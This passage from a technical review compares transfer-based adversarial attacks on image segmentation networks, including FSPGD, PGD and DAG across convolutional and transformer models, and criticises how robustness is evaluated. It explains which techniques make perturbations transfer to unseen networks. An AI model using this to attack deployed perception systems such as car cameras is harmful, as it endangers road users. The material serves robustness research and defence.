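When Park and colleagues tested the two losses separately, the external loss worked well but the internal loss was weak. Weighting them equally throughout was no better than using the external loss alone. Only the gradual shift from internal to external loss clearly improved transfer.

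The claim that same-class features are too alike has only partial support. If that similarity were the main obstacle to transfer, reducing it should have worked reasonably well without the external loss. The claim could be defended by arguing, as the two-car example suggests, that features can become more varied without moving far from their clean values. Park and colleagues make a similar point when they call the losses complementary. But if that is right, the main obstacle is that features stay close to their clean values, and the lack of variety within a class is at most a secondary problem.

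The gradual shift may also help simply because the internal loss gives the attack a better start. On the clean image, every feature vector has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself. That is the maximum, so the external loss has no gradient there. FSPGD starts from random noise, which gives the external loss a gradient, but the first steps may then largely follow the direction in which the noise happened to push the features. The internal loss already has a gradient on the clean image. If a better start is why the shift helps, a few early steps with ordinary cross-entropy might help just as much, but Park and colleagues didn't try that.

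The mask also makes the claim harder to test. It selects pairs of positions with similar features anywhere in the image, including neighbouring positions on the same car or two patches of road. In most street scenes, such pairs probably far outnumber those that link two separate cars, so an improvement from the internal loss can't show that similarity between separate objects was the problem. A mask based on the label map could test the claim directly by restricting the loss to separate objects of one class.

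Transfer also depended on which layer was attacked, and the middle layers of the backbone gave the best results. Park and colleagues suggest that early layers contain only simple textures and late ones are too specific to the surrogate. This fits the earlier evidence that the backbone matters more than the context module, since an attack on the middle of the backbone doesn't use the layers after it. The choice of layer might also help explain why RP-PGD transfers so badly despite attacking features, if its class averages come from the late features that feed the final classifier.

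For ResNet101, Park and colleagues say they used the tenth block of the stage "Conv3_x". In the usual numbering that stage has only four blocks, so they probably mean the next stage, which has 23. Anyone repeating the experiment should check their published code.

### How far to trust the FSPGD results

Some of FSPGD's advantage may come from tuning. Park and colleagues used the target networks' scores to choose the layer with the best average transfer, then used that layer for the main results. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole 32-point gap between FSPGD and PGD, because FSPGD also beat the label-based attacks at every value of $\tau$ tested. Choosing the layer on a separate target network would remove the doubt.

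Perturbation size may also matter. Park and colleagues don't report image-quality scores, so it isn't clear how much of the budget each attack used. If the feature losses give steadier gradients than the cross-entropy, FSPGD's perturbations would be larger.

Park and colleagues also left the most informative rivals out of their comparison. They cite several classifier attacks that already target intermediate features but didn't adapt any to segmentation, so it is unclear whether FSPGD's particular losses matter or whether almost any attack on the middle of the backbone would do as well. They didn't test dynamic scaling or TranSegPGD either. Song and colleagues' comparison could have provided an independent check, but it doesn't include FSPGD.

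Against adversarially trained targets, FSPGD loses most of its advantage. Park and colleagues used ResNet101 surrogates to attack networks trained with two forms of adversarial training. In the 16 comparisons with PGD, FSPGD's median advantage was only 2.5 points, and its results ranged from 20 points better to nearly five points worse. Under the stronger defence, which adapts the training to each pixel, FSPGD never lowered a target's score by more than about 11 points from its clean value.

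## How do SegFormer and other transformer networks respond?

Perturbations made on convolutional networks do far less damage to transformer segmentation networks than to other convolutional ones. In Cityscapes tests by Park and colleagues, PGD perturbations made on a PSPNet with ResNet50 lowered the mIoU of a PSPNet with ResNet101 from 65.65% to 18.80%, but lowered SegFormer's only from 60.58% to 48.92%. Attacks made on SegFormer transferred much better to the convolutional networks. A general gap between convolutional and transformer networks explains this asymmetry poorly, because a transformer surrogate was no better than a convolutional one at attacking SegFormer. Much of the asymmetry probably arises because the convolutional networks in these tests were unusually easy to disrupt.

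### What is different inside a transformer

A transformer's first layer, the patch embedding, turns small patches of the image into a list of vectors, which the later layers process. SETR, an early transformer segmentation network, cuts the image into separate squares of 16×16 pixels. SegFormer uses smaller, overlapping patches, which it converts with an ordinary 7×7 convolution that moves four pixels at a time. A standard ResNet also starts with a 7×7 convolution, so the two networks' first layers are quite similar.

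The larger difference comes afterwards, in self-attention. From the vector at each position $i$, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. With $d$ for the length of the queries and keys, the output at position $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

A convolution applies the same weights to every image, whereas the attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the image. A perturbation can therefore change both the values and the weights that mix them. An attacker with a convolutional surrogate gets no gradient through the attention weights, so any effect the perturbation has on them is incidental.

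SegFormer also has no dilated convolutions, so it lacks the regular gaps between filter taps that a perturbation might exploit in a network that uses them.

Mask2Former changes the output as well. Instead of classifying each pixel separately, it predicts a fixed number of candidate regions. Region $r$ has a probability $p_r(c)$ for each class $c$ and a mask $m_r(i)$, which gives the probability that pixel $i$ belongs to the region. The score for class $c$ at pixel $i$ is

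$$s_c(i)=\sum_r p_r(c)\,m_r(i).$$

Mask2Former predicts one class for all the pixels of a region. Changing that prediction can relabel a whole car, but damaging a few of the car's pixels may change nothing. The Mask2Former in these tests has a Swin backbone, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

None of this protects a transformer from an attacker who has its weights. White-box PGD lowered SegFormer to 1.06% mIoU and Mask2Former to 0.45%, slightly below the convolutional networks' scores. He et al. show an attacked image in which MaskFormer, the predecessor of Mask2Former, labels every pixel "towel".

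### Transfer in both directions

Park and colleagues used 20 steps and a budget of 8 on Cityscapes. Their SegFormer is B0, the smallest version. The table gives retained mIoU in percent under plain PGD. A dash marks pairs with the same backbone, which they left out.

| Surrogate | PSPNet, ResNet50 | DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | PSPNet, ResNet101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
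| PSPNet, ResNet50 | 3 (white-box) | – | 29 | 29 | 81 | 87 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | – | 3 (white-box) | 34 | 33 | 83 | 89 |
| PSPNet, ResNet101 | 15 | 19 | 3 (white-box) | – | 81 | 87 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 24 | 25 | – | 3 (white-box) | 82 | 89 |
| SegFormer | 46 | 55 | 49 | 57 | 2 (white-box) | 71 |
| Mask2Former | 61 | 69 | 64 | 72 | 81 | 1 (white-box) |

Perturbations made against SegFormer lowered the score of PSPNet with ResNet50 from 64.62% to 29.94%, or 46% of its original value. SegFormer kept 81% of its own score under perturbations made against that PSPNet. The other three convolutional networks show the same asymmetry, with gaps of 25 to 32 points.

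Switching to a transformer surrogate didn't make the attack on SegFormer more effective. PGD on Mask2Former left SegFormer at 49.30%, slightly higher than with PGD on the PSPNet with ResNet50. A transformer surrogate was more effective against Mask2Former, which kept 71% under the attack from SegFormer and at least 87% under the attacks from convolutional networks.

One mIoU in the published tables is printed as 490.6, presumably a misprint for 49.06. Another entry that looks wrong gives SegFormer 60.41%, almost its clean score, under SegPGD from the PSPNet with ResNet101, although SegPGD from the other three convolutional surrogates left it near 50%. The same 60.41 appears as a Mask2Former result for a different surrogate, so someone may have copied it into the wrong cell. Neither mistake affects the PGD results.

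The clean scores of DeepLabv3 with ResNet50 and PSPNet with ResNet101 (65.90% and 65.65%) are also swapped between the tables. If only the clean scores are in the wrong columns, every percentage above stays the same after rounding. If the column headings are wrong instead, these two networks' results in the last two rows should be swapped.

### The asymmetry in other trained networks

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with networks from MMSegmentation, a public toolkit. Their SegFormer is probably also B0, since its clean score of 76.54% is typical of that version. The next table shows retained mIoU on Cityscapes, first under PGD and then under their own attack, which learns its starting perturbation.

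| Surrogate | Other convolutional networks | SegFormer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 4–10% → 3–7% | 44% → 35% | 54% → 49% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 4–19% → 2–6% | 54% → 37% | 62% → 55% |
| SegFormer | 35–44% → 11–18% | white-box | 55% → 48% |

Transformers were again much harder to attack from a convolutional surrogate than other convolutional networks were. But the asymmetry nearly vanished between SegFormer and the FCN, where PGD examples made on either network left the other with 44% of its score. With DeepLabv3 in place of the FCN, the two directions differed by 15 points, about half the difference in the tests by Park and colleagues.

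SegFormer's 81% is therefore not a fixed property of its design. Liu and colleagues don't state their perturbation budget, which may have been larger than Park and colleagues' and so lowered every score. But a larger budget alone doesn't obviously explain why SegFormer's retained share fell by about 30 points between the studies, while that of convolutional networks attacked with examples made on SegFormer fell by only about 10 points on average. Liu and colleagues' networks also score 13 to 16 points higher on clean images than Park and colleagues' corresponding networks, perhaps because of better training or a higher image resolution.

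SETR kept more of its score than SegFormer against adversarial examples from both convolutional surrogates. Its large, non-overlapping patches could be a reason, since they have less in common with the first layers of a ResNet than SegFormer's overlapping patches do. But SETR also has a different backbone and pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the patches.

### Hard transformers or fragile convolutional networks?

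Attacks mostly transfer poorly even between transformers, which suggests that a gap between transformers and convolutional networks isn't what blocks transfer. Mask2Former was no better than a PSPNet as a surrogate for SegFormer. SETR kept 55% of its score under PGD attacks made on SegFormer, compared with 54% under those made on the FCN. The attack from SegFormer to Mask2Former is the exception.

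These results don't entirely rule out a family gap, because "transformer" is a broad category. SegFormer, SETR and the Swin version of Mask2Former have different backbones with different weights. Attacks can also transfer poorly between convolutional networks with different backbones. When He and colleagues used a MobileNet surrogate on Cityscapes, PGD did about as little damage to ResNet networks as it does here with Mask2Former as the surrogate.

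SegFormer might instead be hard to attack from any surrogate. In Park and colleagues' tests, it kept between 81% and 83% under attacks from all five surrogates. But none of them shares its backbone, and attacks between convolutional networks only become reliably strong when the backbones match. Attacking SegFormer with a perturbation computed on another network with the same backbone would show whether it is hard to attack in general or just unlike the surrogates tested so far.

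Neither explanation accounts for the good transfer from SegFormer to the convolutional networks. The results of DAG, the early attack that assigns each pixel a wrong class, are informative here. The table gives each network's retained mIoU under DAG in the same Cityscapes tests.

| Network tested | DAG made on the network itself | DAG made on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | 36% | 32–47% |
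| DeepLabv3, ResNet50 | 55% | 51–64% |
| PSPNet, ResNet101 | 54% | 50–59% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet101 | 55% | 43–59% |
| SegFormer | 84% | 83–90% |
| Mask2Former | 96% | 81–90% |

It barely matters which network supplied the gradients. DAG perturbations made on SegFormer leave SegFormer with 84% of its score but reduce the PSPNet with ResNet50 to 32%, slightly less than that PSPNet keeps under its own white-box DAG. Since these perturbations damage the target more than the surrogate, they are very unlikely to exploit something the two networks share. More likely, the convolutional networks are sensitive to almost any fine-grained change of this size.

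The random start may be responsible. Park and colleagues begin their attacks with uniform noise of up to 8 per colour value, a typical change of about 4.6. If DAG's own steps are small, most of its perturbation is still that noise. Plain noise might then do similar damage, but they didn't test it separately. Mask2Former doesn't quite fit this account, because DAG examples made on it damaged it less than those made on other networks.

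This fragility seems specific to the Cityscapes networks rather than common to all convolutional networks. On Pascal VOC, DAG examples made on the PSPNet with ResNet50 left the two ResNet101 targets with 80% of their scores. PGD examples made on the same PSPNet left them with 70% and 72%, not far below SegFormer's 81% on Cityscapes. The contrast between 29% and 81% on Cityscapes may therefore exaggerate how unusual SegFormer is. Park and colleagues didn't attack SegFormer on Pascal VOC, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

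The fragility of convolutional targets can also explain most of the apparent success of transformer surrogates. In seven of the eight transfers from a transformer to a convolutional network, DAG did more damage than PGD, even though DAG hardly affected the transformers themselves. PGD's damage in those transfers is therefore only weak evidence that its perturbations transferred anything specific to SegFormer or Mask2Former.

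Very little seems to transfer in the other direction, from convolutional networks to SegFormer. With the four convolutional surrogates, PGD left SegFormer with 81% to 83%, and DAG left it with 83% to 86%. For each surrogate, PGD lowered SegFormer's share by only two to five points more than DAG did.

Mask2Former also comes with a ResNet backbone, so an experimenter could separate the effect of the backbone from that of the output design. The experimenter would attack the ResNet version with adversarial examples made on a PSPNet that started from the same ResNet weights. If its score collapses, as DeepLabv3's does in such pairs, then the Swin backbone protected Mask2Former here. If it keeps most of its score, then more of the protection came from mask classification.

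### Do stronger attacks close the gap?

FSPGD, which attacks features instead of labels, damaged SegFormer more than any other attack that Park and colleagues tried, but SegFormer remained usable. FSPGD images made on the PSPNet with ResNet50 lowered SegFormer's score to 41.30%, or 68% of its clean score. The same images lowered the PSPNet with ResNet101 to 5.12%, or 8% of its clean score. Across the four convolutional surrogates, SegFormer kept 60% to 68% of its clean score and Mask2Former kept 54% to 69%.

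FSPGD's gains over PGD were largest against transformers for only one of the four convolutional surrogates that Park and colleagues tested, the PSPNet with ResNet101, although they write that the gains are largest whenever the attack crosses from convolutional networks to transformers. With that surrogate, PGD had already lowered the convolutional targets' scores so far that little room remained. With the PSPNet with ResNet50 as the surrogate, FSPGD improved on PGD by 7.6 points against SegFormer and by 13.7 points against the PSPNet with ResNet101. Its lead over the momentum attack NI was also modest on SegFormer, between three and six points.

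Transformer surrogates worked better with FSPGD than with PGD. FSPGD examples made on SegFormer left the convolutional networks with 16% to 33% of their scores, and those made on Mask2Former left them with 24% to 39%. SegFormer kept 61% of its score against the examples made on Mask2Former, about the same as against those from the best convolutional surrogate, so a transformer surrogate gave no advantage here either.

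For SegFormer, attacking the first layer of the first transformer block gave the best average transfer. This does not fit well with the claim by Park and colleagues that middle layers transfer best because early ones hold only simple textures. Simple textures may be much of what SegFormer shares with a ResNet, and the fragile convolutional targets may be especially sensitive to changes in them.

Resizing the image (DI) or blurring the gradient (TI) made attacks transfer worse from SegFormer and Mask2Former to all four convolutional networks. Plain PGD on SegFormer left the PSPNet with ResNet50 at 29.94%, compared with 41.92% for DI and 50.60% for TI. This makes sense if the convolutional networks are sensitive to fine-grained noise, because blurring removes it and resizing probably weakens it.

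The two studies got different results with momentum. Park and colleagues found that NI barely helped against convolutional networks when SegFormer was the surrogate, while Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the scores of all eight convolutional targets by 6 to 12 points. Momentum steadies the direction of the attack, which helps only if the direction matters. The difference therefore also fits the idea that the convolutional networks Park and colleagues tested were reacting largely to noise.

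The learned starting perturbation of Liu and colleagues improved transfer from SegFormer to convolutional networks the most. On average, the convolutional networks kept 41% of their scores under PGD, 30% with momentum and 15% with the learned start. But GCNet, the second network used to evaluate the starting perturbation, is convolutional, so the attack already used the type of network it targeted. A second network isn't enough by itself, since EBAD also used GCNet and transferred no better than PGD. The learned start helped much less with SETR, where the share of the score kept fell only from 50% with momentum to 48%.

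The results of changing the second network support the same conclusion. With DeepLabv3 as the surrogate, using SegFormer as the second network instead of an FCN or a PSPNet lowered SETR's mIoU from about 45% to 42%. SETR still kept more than half of its clean mIoU, even though the attacker had both a convolutional network and a transformer.

### Visible patches

The strongest support for a gap between the families comes from *SwitchPatch*, whose patches transfer better between SegFormer and SETR than between either of them and DeepLabV3. The patches sit on a stop sign and change how a network labels the sign when a traffic cone appears nearby. In one scenario, the attacker wants the sign labeled correctly without the cone and as a building with it. The attack succeeds only if both outputs match the attacker's choice. The next table averages the success rates over three such scenarios.

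| Patch made on | DeepLabV3 | SegFormer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | – | 35% | 33% |
| SegFormer | 32% | – | 58% |
| SETR | 24% | 50% | – |

The patch attack showed almost no asymmetry between SegFormer and DeepLabV3, unlike the PGD results. Fragility to faint noise across the image should matter little for this attack, because the attacker has to produce a chosen label with a patch in one place.

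The comparison is also limited because the attacks differ. These patches are visible and change a small area strongly, whereas a PGD perturbation changes the whole image slightly. A patch may transfer between SegFormer and SETR because both use distant context in similar ways, even if their responses to faint noise differ. Success on a single sign also doesn't show how an attack affects mIoU.

One control in *SwitchPatch* does show a difference in how the networks use context. The attack normally gives the sign's pixels a weight of 0.9 in the loss and all other pixels 0.2. Without these weights, the white-box success rate on DeepLabV3 fell by only two or three points, from about 90%. On SegFormer and SETR, it fell from 75–88% to 4–11%. Self-attention could explain this. If a patch influences labels across the whole image, the loss from all those other pixels also affects how the patch is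 optimized and can outweigh the loss from the few pixels of the sign.

### The same gap in image classifiers

Classifiers show a similar but less regular gap between convolutional networks and transformers. The ten-step PGD images that Liu and colleagues made on a ResNet50 classifier fooled four ordinary convolutional classifiers 13% to 37% of the time. Among the transformers, they fooled ViT 4% of the time, Visformer 11% and Swin 13%. ViT, which cuts the image into large separate patches as SETR does, was by far the hardest to fool. Swin was about as hard to fool as the two most resistant convolutional networks, so attention alone doesn't predict how well an attack transfers.

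The surrogate's gradient may be part of the obstacle. The Skip Gradient Method, which reduces the contribution of ResNet's residual branches, roughly doubled the success rate on all three transformers, to 8%, 21% and 24%, while the rates on the convolutional classifiers rose by about a half to three-quarters. The features that ResNet's residual branches learn therefore seem even less useful for attacking transformers than for attacking other convolutional networks. SegFormer would be a good target for testing this in segmentation, because plain PGD from ResNet surrogates has so little effect on it.

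Among classifiers, attacks made on transformers may transfer more broadly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reported clearly higher average success rates for attacks from two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, than for attacks from convolutional networks. The varied targets included Mixer and ResMLP, which divide the image into patches but have no self-attention, so a shared way of processing patches might matter as much as attention does.

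## Can published transfer figures be compared, and do they show that a deployed network is safe?

Transfer figures from different papers are mostly not comparable, even when the papers attack the same architectures with nearly the same settings. Comparing attacks within one paper is more reliable. High scores under transferred attacks are also poor evidence that a deployed network is safe, because at least one published defence scores well in such tests but fails completely once the attacker has the network's weights.

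### One pair, three results

Three papers made plain PGD perturbations on a PSPNet with ResNet50 and tested them on a PSPNet with ResNet101, all on Pascal VOC.

| | Gu and colleagues, 2021 | Jia and colleagues, 2023 | Park and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (0-to-255 scale) | 7.65 | 8 | 8 |
| Step size | 2.55 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of steps | 5, the best on the targets | 20 | 20 |
| Starting point | clean image | random noise | random noise |
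| Target's clean mIoU | 79.11% | 79.11% | 78.39% |
| Target's attacked mIoU | 37.06% | 36.91% | 54.73% |
| Retained mIoU | 47% | 47% | 70% |

The last two columns have identical listed settings, so those settings can't explain the 18-point gap between them. The first two columns agree despite differing in every attack setting, but the other pairs in the same papers show that this agreement is partly luck. The scores below are again mIoU in percent under plain PGD.

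| Surrogate (ResNet50) | Target (ResNet101) | Gu | Jia | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | PSPNet | 37.06 | 36.91 | 54.73 |
| PSPNet | DeepLabv3 | 38.98 | 38.59 | 59.41 |
| DeepLabv3 | PSPNet | 22.01 | 32.49 | 52.96 |
| DeepLabv3 | DeepLabv3 | 22.58 | 33.81 | 56.35 |

With the DeepLabv3 surrogate, Gu's and Jia's results differ by more than ten points, although the trained networks were almost certainly the same. Jia's extra steps probably explain much of this gap, but then they should also have hurt transfer from the PSPNet surrogate, and they didn't. The random start, smaller steps or slightly larger budget may have offset the effect of the extra steps there. Neither paper varies these settings one at a time, so their effects can't be separated.

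The gap between Jia's and Park's results must come from something outside the listed settings, such as the trained networks, the image preprocessing or the attack code. Their results for two other attacks, NI (momentum) and TI (blurred gradients), on the same PSPNet pair narrow down the cause a little.

| Attack | Jia | Park | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.91 | 54.73 | 17.8 |
| NI | 30.18 | 33.49 | 3.3 |
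| TI | 35.43 | 64.50 | 29.1 |

The surrogate is more likely than the target to explain PGD's weaker result in Park, because NI should also have done much worse if the target were harder to disrupt. If the surrogate's gradient keeps changing direction, PGD's steps partly cancel and leave a smaller perturbation, which NI's momentum corrects for. Comparing the sizes of the PGD perturbations in the two papers would test this, but neither paper reports them. The difference in TI results may only reflect different blur widths.

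Differences in training could also affect transfer. In Park's tests, the PSPNet with ResNet50 scores higher on clean images than the one with ResNet101 (80.22% and 78.39%), but in the other two papers the one with ResNet101 scores higher. Park's two networks may therefore come from different training recipes, which would make them less alike and hinder transfer.

Input resolution is harder to assess. Park and colleagues used each network's public preprocessing without listing the image sizes, and the other two papers don't list theirs either. A resize between the attack and the target could easily produce a gap of 18 points, given how much Gu's fixed-size attack weakened when the image shrank to 75%. However, TI's blurred perturbations should survive resizing best, yet they did worst in Park's tests.

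Running one attack program on both sets of networks would largely explain why the scores differ. If the difference remained, it would be due to training, and if it disappeared, the cause would be the preprocessing or the code.

Jia's and Park's tests of NI on Cityscapes also gave similar results for PSPNet with ResNet101, which retained 22% in Jia's tests and 23% in Park's. SegFormer retained 57% in Jia's tests and 73% in Park's under the same attack, but the two SegFormers had clean scores of 81.08% and 60.58%, so they were very different networks.

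These gaps make it risky to rank attacks across papers. On the PSPNet pair, dynamic scaling left a lower score in Gu's tests (16.10%) than FSPGD did in Park's (22.24%), but plain PGD also did much more damage in Gu's tests. Compared with plain PGD in the same paper, dynamic scaling lowered the score by a further 57% and FSPGD by a further 59%. Even that comparison is shaky, because dynamic scaling ran for 1,000 steps and FSPGD for 20.

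### Controls for a transfer test

The most useful missing control is random noise that changes the image as much as the attack actually did. Without it, a target network's general fragility to noise can be mistaken for successful transfer. Matching the noise to the attack's budget is not enough, because SegTrans changed images more than twice as much as PGD did at the same budget. Each attack therefore needs its own noise control.

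Of these four groups, only Song and colleagues report such a test. Gaussian noise lowered mIoU by 2.53 points, whereas SegTrans lowered the DeepLabv3+ target's mIoU by about 60 points on Pascal VOC. They don't state the strength of the noise, but a matched control would change the conclusion only if the noise they used was far too weak. The control matters more for Park's Cityscapes networks, which lost much of their score under DAG perturbations whichever network supplied the gradients.

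Papers also need to disclose which networks share a backbone and which weights the backbones started from. Transfer is so much stronger between networks with the same backbone that an average over mixed pairs mainly reflects how many pairs of each kind the experimenter included. Gu and colleagues underline the results for backbones of the same type, and Park and colleagues say that they exclude pairs with the same backbone. None of the four papers gives the starting weights, although these may matter as much as the architecture.

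Results at several step counts show whether one attack won only because the chosen number of steps suited it. Gu and colleagues plot the targets' scores over the whole run. Song and colleagues do the same for SegTrans, which levelled off after five steps and did best at ten, their default. They measured this on target networks, so results at the default may slightly overstate how well SegTrans transfers. The other two papers report results only at 20 steps. Ideally, experimenters would choose the number of steps using a separate network and still publish the full curve.

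Absolute and retained mIoU should be reported together, because either can mislead alone. Under NI from a PSPNet with ResNet50, an FCN scored 37.02% in Jia's tests and 32.94% in Park's. The FCN retained similar shares of its clean score, 54% in Jia's tests and 55% in Park's. Park's absolute score is four points lower because that FCN had a lower clean score. All four papers report clean scores, so readers can at least calculate the retained shares themselves.

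The last control is repetition with different random seeds. Song and colleagues repeated SegTrans with several seeds and found small standard errors. These repeats cover the randomness of the attack, which mostly averages out over 1,449 images anyway, but not the randomness of training. The gap between Jia's and Park's figures suggests that the choice of trained network can matter far more. Training each architecture three times would take a lot of compute, but without it, a two-point advantage on a single trained pair is weak evidence.

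| Reported | Gu | Jia | Park | Song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from random noise | no | no | no | one figure |
| Starting weights of backbones | no | no | no | no |
| Several step counts | yes | no | no | own attack only |
| Actual size of the perturbation | no | no | no | yes |
| Several attack seeds | no | no | no | own attack only |
| Several training runs | no | no | no | no |

### Adversarially trained targets

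Adversarially trained networks usually keep most of their score under transferred attacks. The next table gives mIoU in percent on Pascal VOC. "Standard" means ordinary adversarial training, and DDC-AT is a variant that uses extra network branches during training. The last column gives results for dynamic scaling in Gu and FSPGD in Park.

| Study | Target and its training | Surrogate | Clean | PGD | Stronger attack |
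|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu | PSPNet ResNet50, standard | FCN-8s VGG16 | 73.46 | 67.66 | 66.89 |
| Gu | PSPNet ResNet50, standard | PSPNet ResNet50 | 73.46 | 65.70 | 64.41 |
| Gu | DeepLabv3 ResNet50, standard | PSPNet ResNet50 | 71.42 | 59.48 | 57.58 |
| Park | PSPNet ResNet50, standard | DeepLabv3 ResNet101 | 73.53 | 69.21 | 57.77 |
| Park | DeepLabv3 ResNet50, standard | PSPNet ResNet101 | 69.69 | 62.27 | 67.02 |
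| Park | PSPNet ResNet101, standard | DeepLabv3 ResNet101 | 76.34 | 71.99 | 51.86 |
| Park | PSPNet ResNet50, DDC-AT | DeepLabv3 ResNet101 | 74.00 | 71.02 | 66.13 |

A defender who tested the first Park network only with PGD would conclude that it loses about four points under attack. FSPGD, with the same surrogate and budget, lowers the score by almost 16 points. On the next network, FSPGD lowers the score less than PGD does, so neither attack is a reliable test by itself.

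The largest fall is to 51.86%, although Park and colleagues single out the one to 57.77%. The surrogate and target for the 51.86% result both have a ResNet101 backbone, a pairing that Park and colleagues say they avoid. One set of RP-PGD results on the defended networks is identical to the PGD results in all eight columns, probably because of a copying error.

Song and colleagues report much more damage. They adversarially trained a DeepLabv3+ with FGSM and with SegPGD, and SegTrans still reduced it to below 40% mIoU. They also separately tested two defences that need less computation, removing up to 90% of the network's weights and adding Gaussian noise to the attacked images. Both lowered the score on clean images but barely changed the score on attacked images.

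### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety

Any single attack can only show that a network does at least this badly. Write $m(\delta)$ for the network's score under a perturbation $\delta$. Then

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} m(\delta)\;\le\; m(\delta_{\text{transfer}}),$$

where the left side is the worst score that any perturbation within the budget could cause. A transfer test measures the right side, and the gap between the two sides can be enormous.

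Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, measured how badly a DDC-AT network does against an attacker who has its weights. Their attack, SEA, runs three attacks with different losses and keeps the worst result:

- One loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output and the label. Its gradient fades to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong, so the attack concentrates on the others.
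- Another is cross-entropy with the misclassified pixels left out.
- The last also leaves them out, but divides each remaining pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class.

The division by class size makes the attack aim at mIoU. With $TP_s$, $FP_s$ and $FN_s$ for the true positives, false positives and false negatives of class $s$, and $N_s$ for its number of pixels,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}\le\frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

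Lowering the right side for every class therefore forces the mIoU down, and the attacker can work on it one image at a time.

SEA reduced a PSPNet with ResNet50 trained by DDC-AT from 76.0% mIoU to 0.1% at a budget of 2 and 0.0% at a budget of 8. In Park's tests at a budget of 8, a network with the same architecture and training method retained 89% of its score under FSPGD and 96% under PGD. The networks' clean scores differ by two points, so they may not be the same trained network, but that can't plausibly explain such a large gap between the attack results.

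Exposing the problem depended mostly on access to the weights and didn't require an especially clever attack. Croce and colleagues write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at a budget of 2, but in their own results it leaves the network with 2.2%.

SEA matters more for networks that really are robust. Croce and colleagues trained a segmentation network whose backbone came from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. At a budget of 8, its mIoU was 34.6% under SEA, compared with 75.9% on clean images. At a budget of 12, its mIoU was 26.4% under CosPGD, 15.8% under SegPGD and 5.5% under SEA. The 46% of clean mIoU that it retained under SEA at a budget of 8 is much better evidence of robustness than the 89% that the DDC-AT network retained under a transferred attack.

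The white-box result is less relevant, but not irrelevant, to a network whose owner keeps the weights secret. It doesn't prove that an outsider could cause a similar collapse, because losses that do more damage on the surrogate often transfer no better, and Croce and colleagues didn't test whether SEA's perturbations transfer.

But secrecy protects a network only while it lasts. Even with an unsuitable surrogate, an outsider can do far more damage with a stronger attack such as FSPGD than with plain PGD. An attacker could also try several surrogates and might find one that shares the target's backbone, since many segmentation networks start from public classifiers. Even plain PGD usually works then. The relevant figure for a defender is the network's lowest score across all the attacks and surrogates an outsider could reasonably try.

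Mean scores can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a network scores 65% IoU on each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and an attack makes it miss every pedestrian while barely affecting the other classes. The mIoU falls only to about 61.6%, so the network retains about 95% of its score. None of these papers reports how the damage varies from image to image, which matters because an attacker can choose the scene.

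Transfer tests are still useful alongside white-box tests. *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, recommends adding black-box attacks to PGD-based tests. A network's gradients can make a white-box attack less effective even when the network isn't robust, a problem known as gradient masking. If a perturbation from another network does more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box test was too weak.

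### Digital images and physical scenes

All of these experiments add the perturbation to a stored image and pass the result straight to the network. That is a fair model of an attacker who can alter the image file, for instance before uploading it, but a poor model of one who wants to fool a car's camera. The second attacker can't shift every pixel by up to 8, including those in the sky, and has to change an object in the scene. The change must then work at different distances and viewing angles, in different lighting, and despite sensor noise and the camera's processing, probably over many frames.

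These obstacles might make a transferred perturbation useless in the street, especially since mild blur or compression weakens an attack that wasn't designed to withstand them. But an attacker can prepare for such changes, and a sticker may alter its small area by far more than 8. A network that resists every faint perturbation in this literature could therefore still fail when someone puts a printed pattern on a stop sign. Song and colleagues mention stickers that mislead traffic-sign recognition as a motive for their work, but their tests are all digital.
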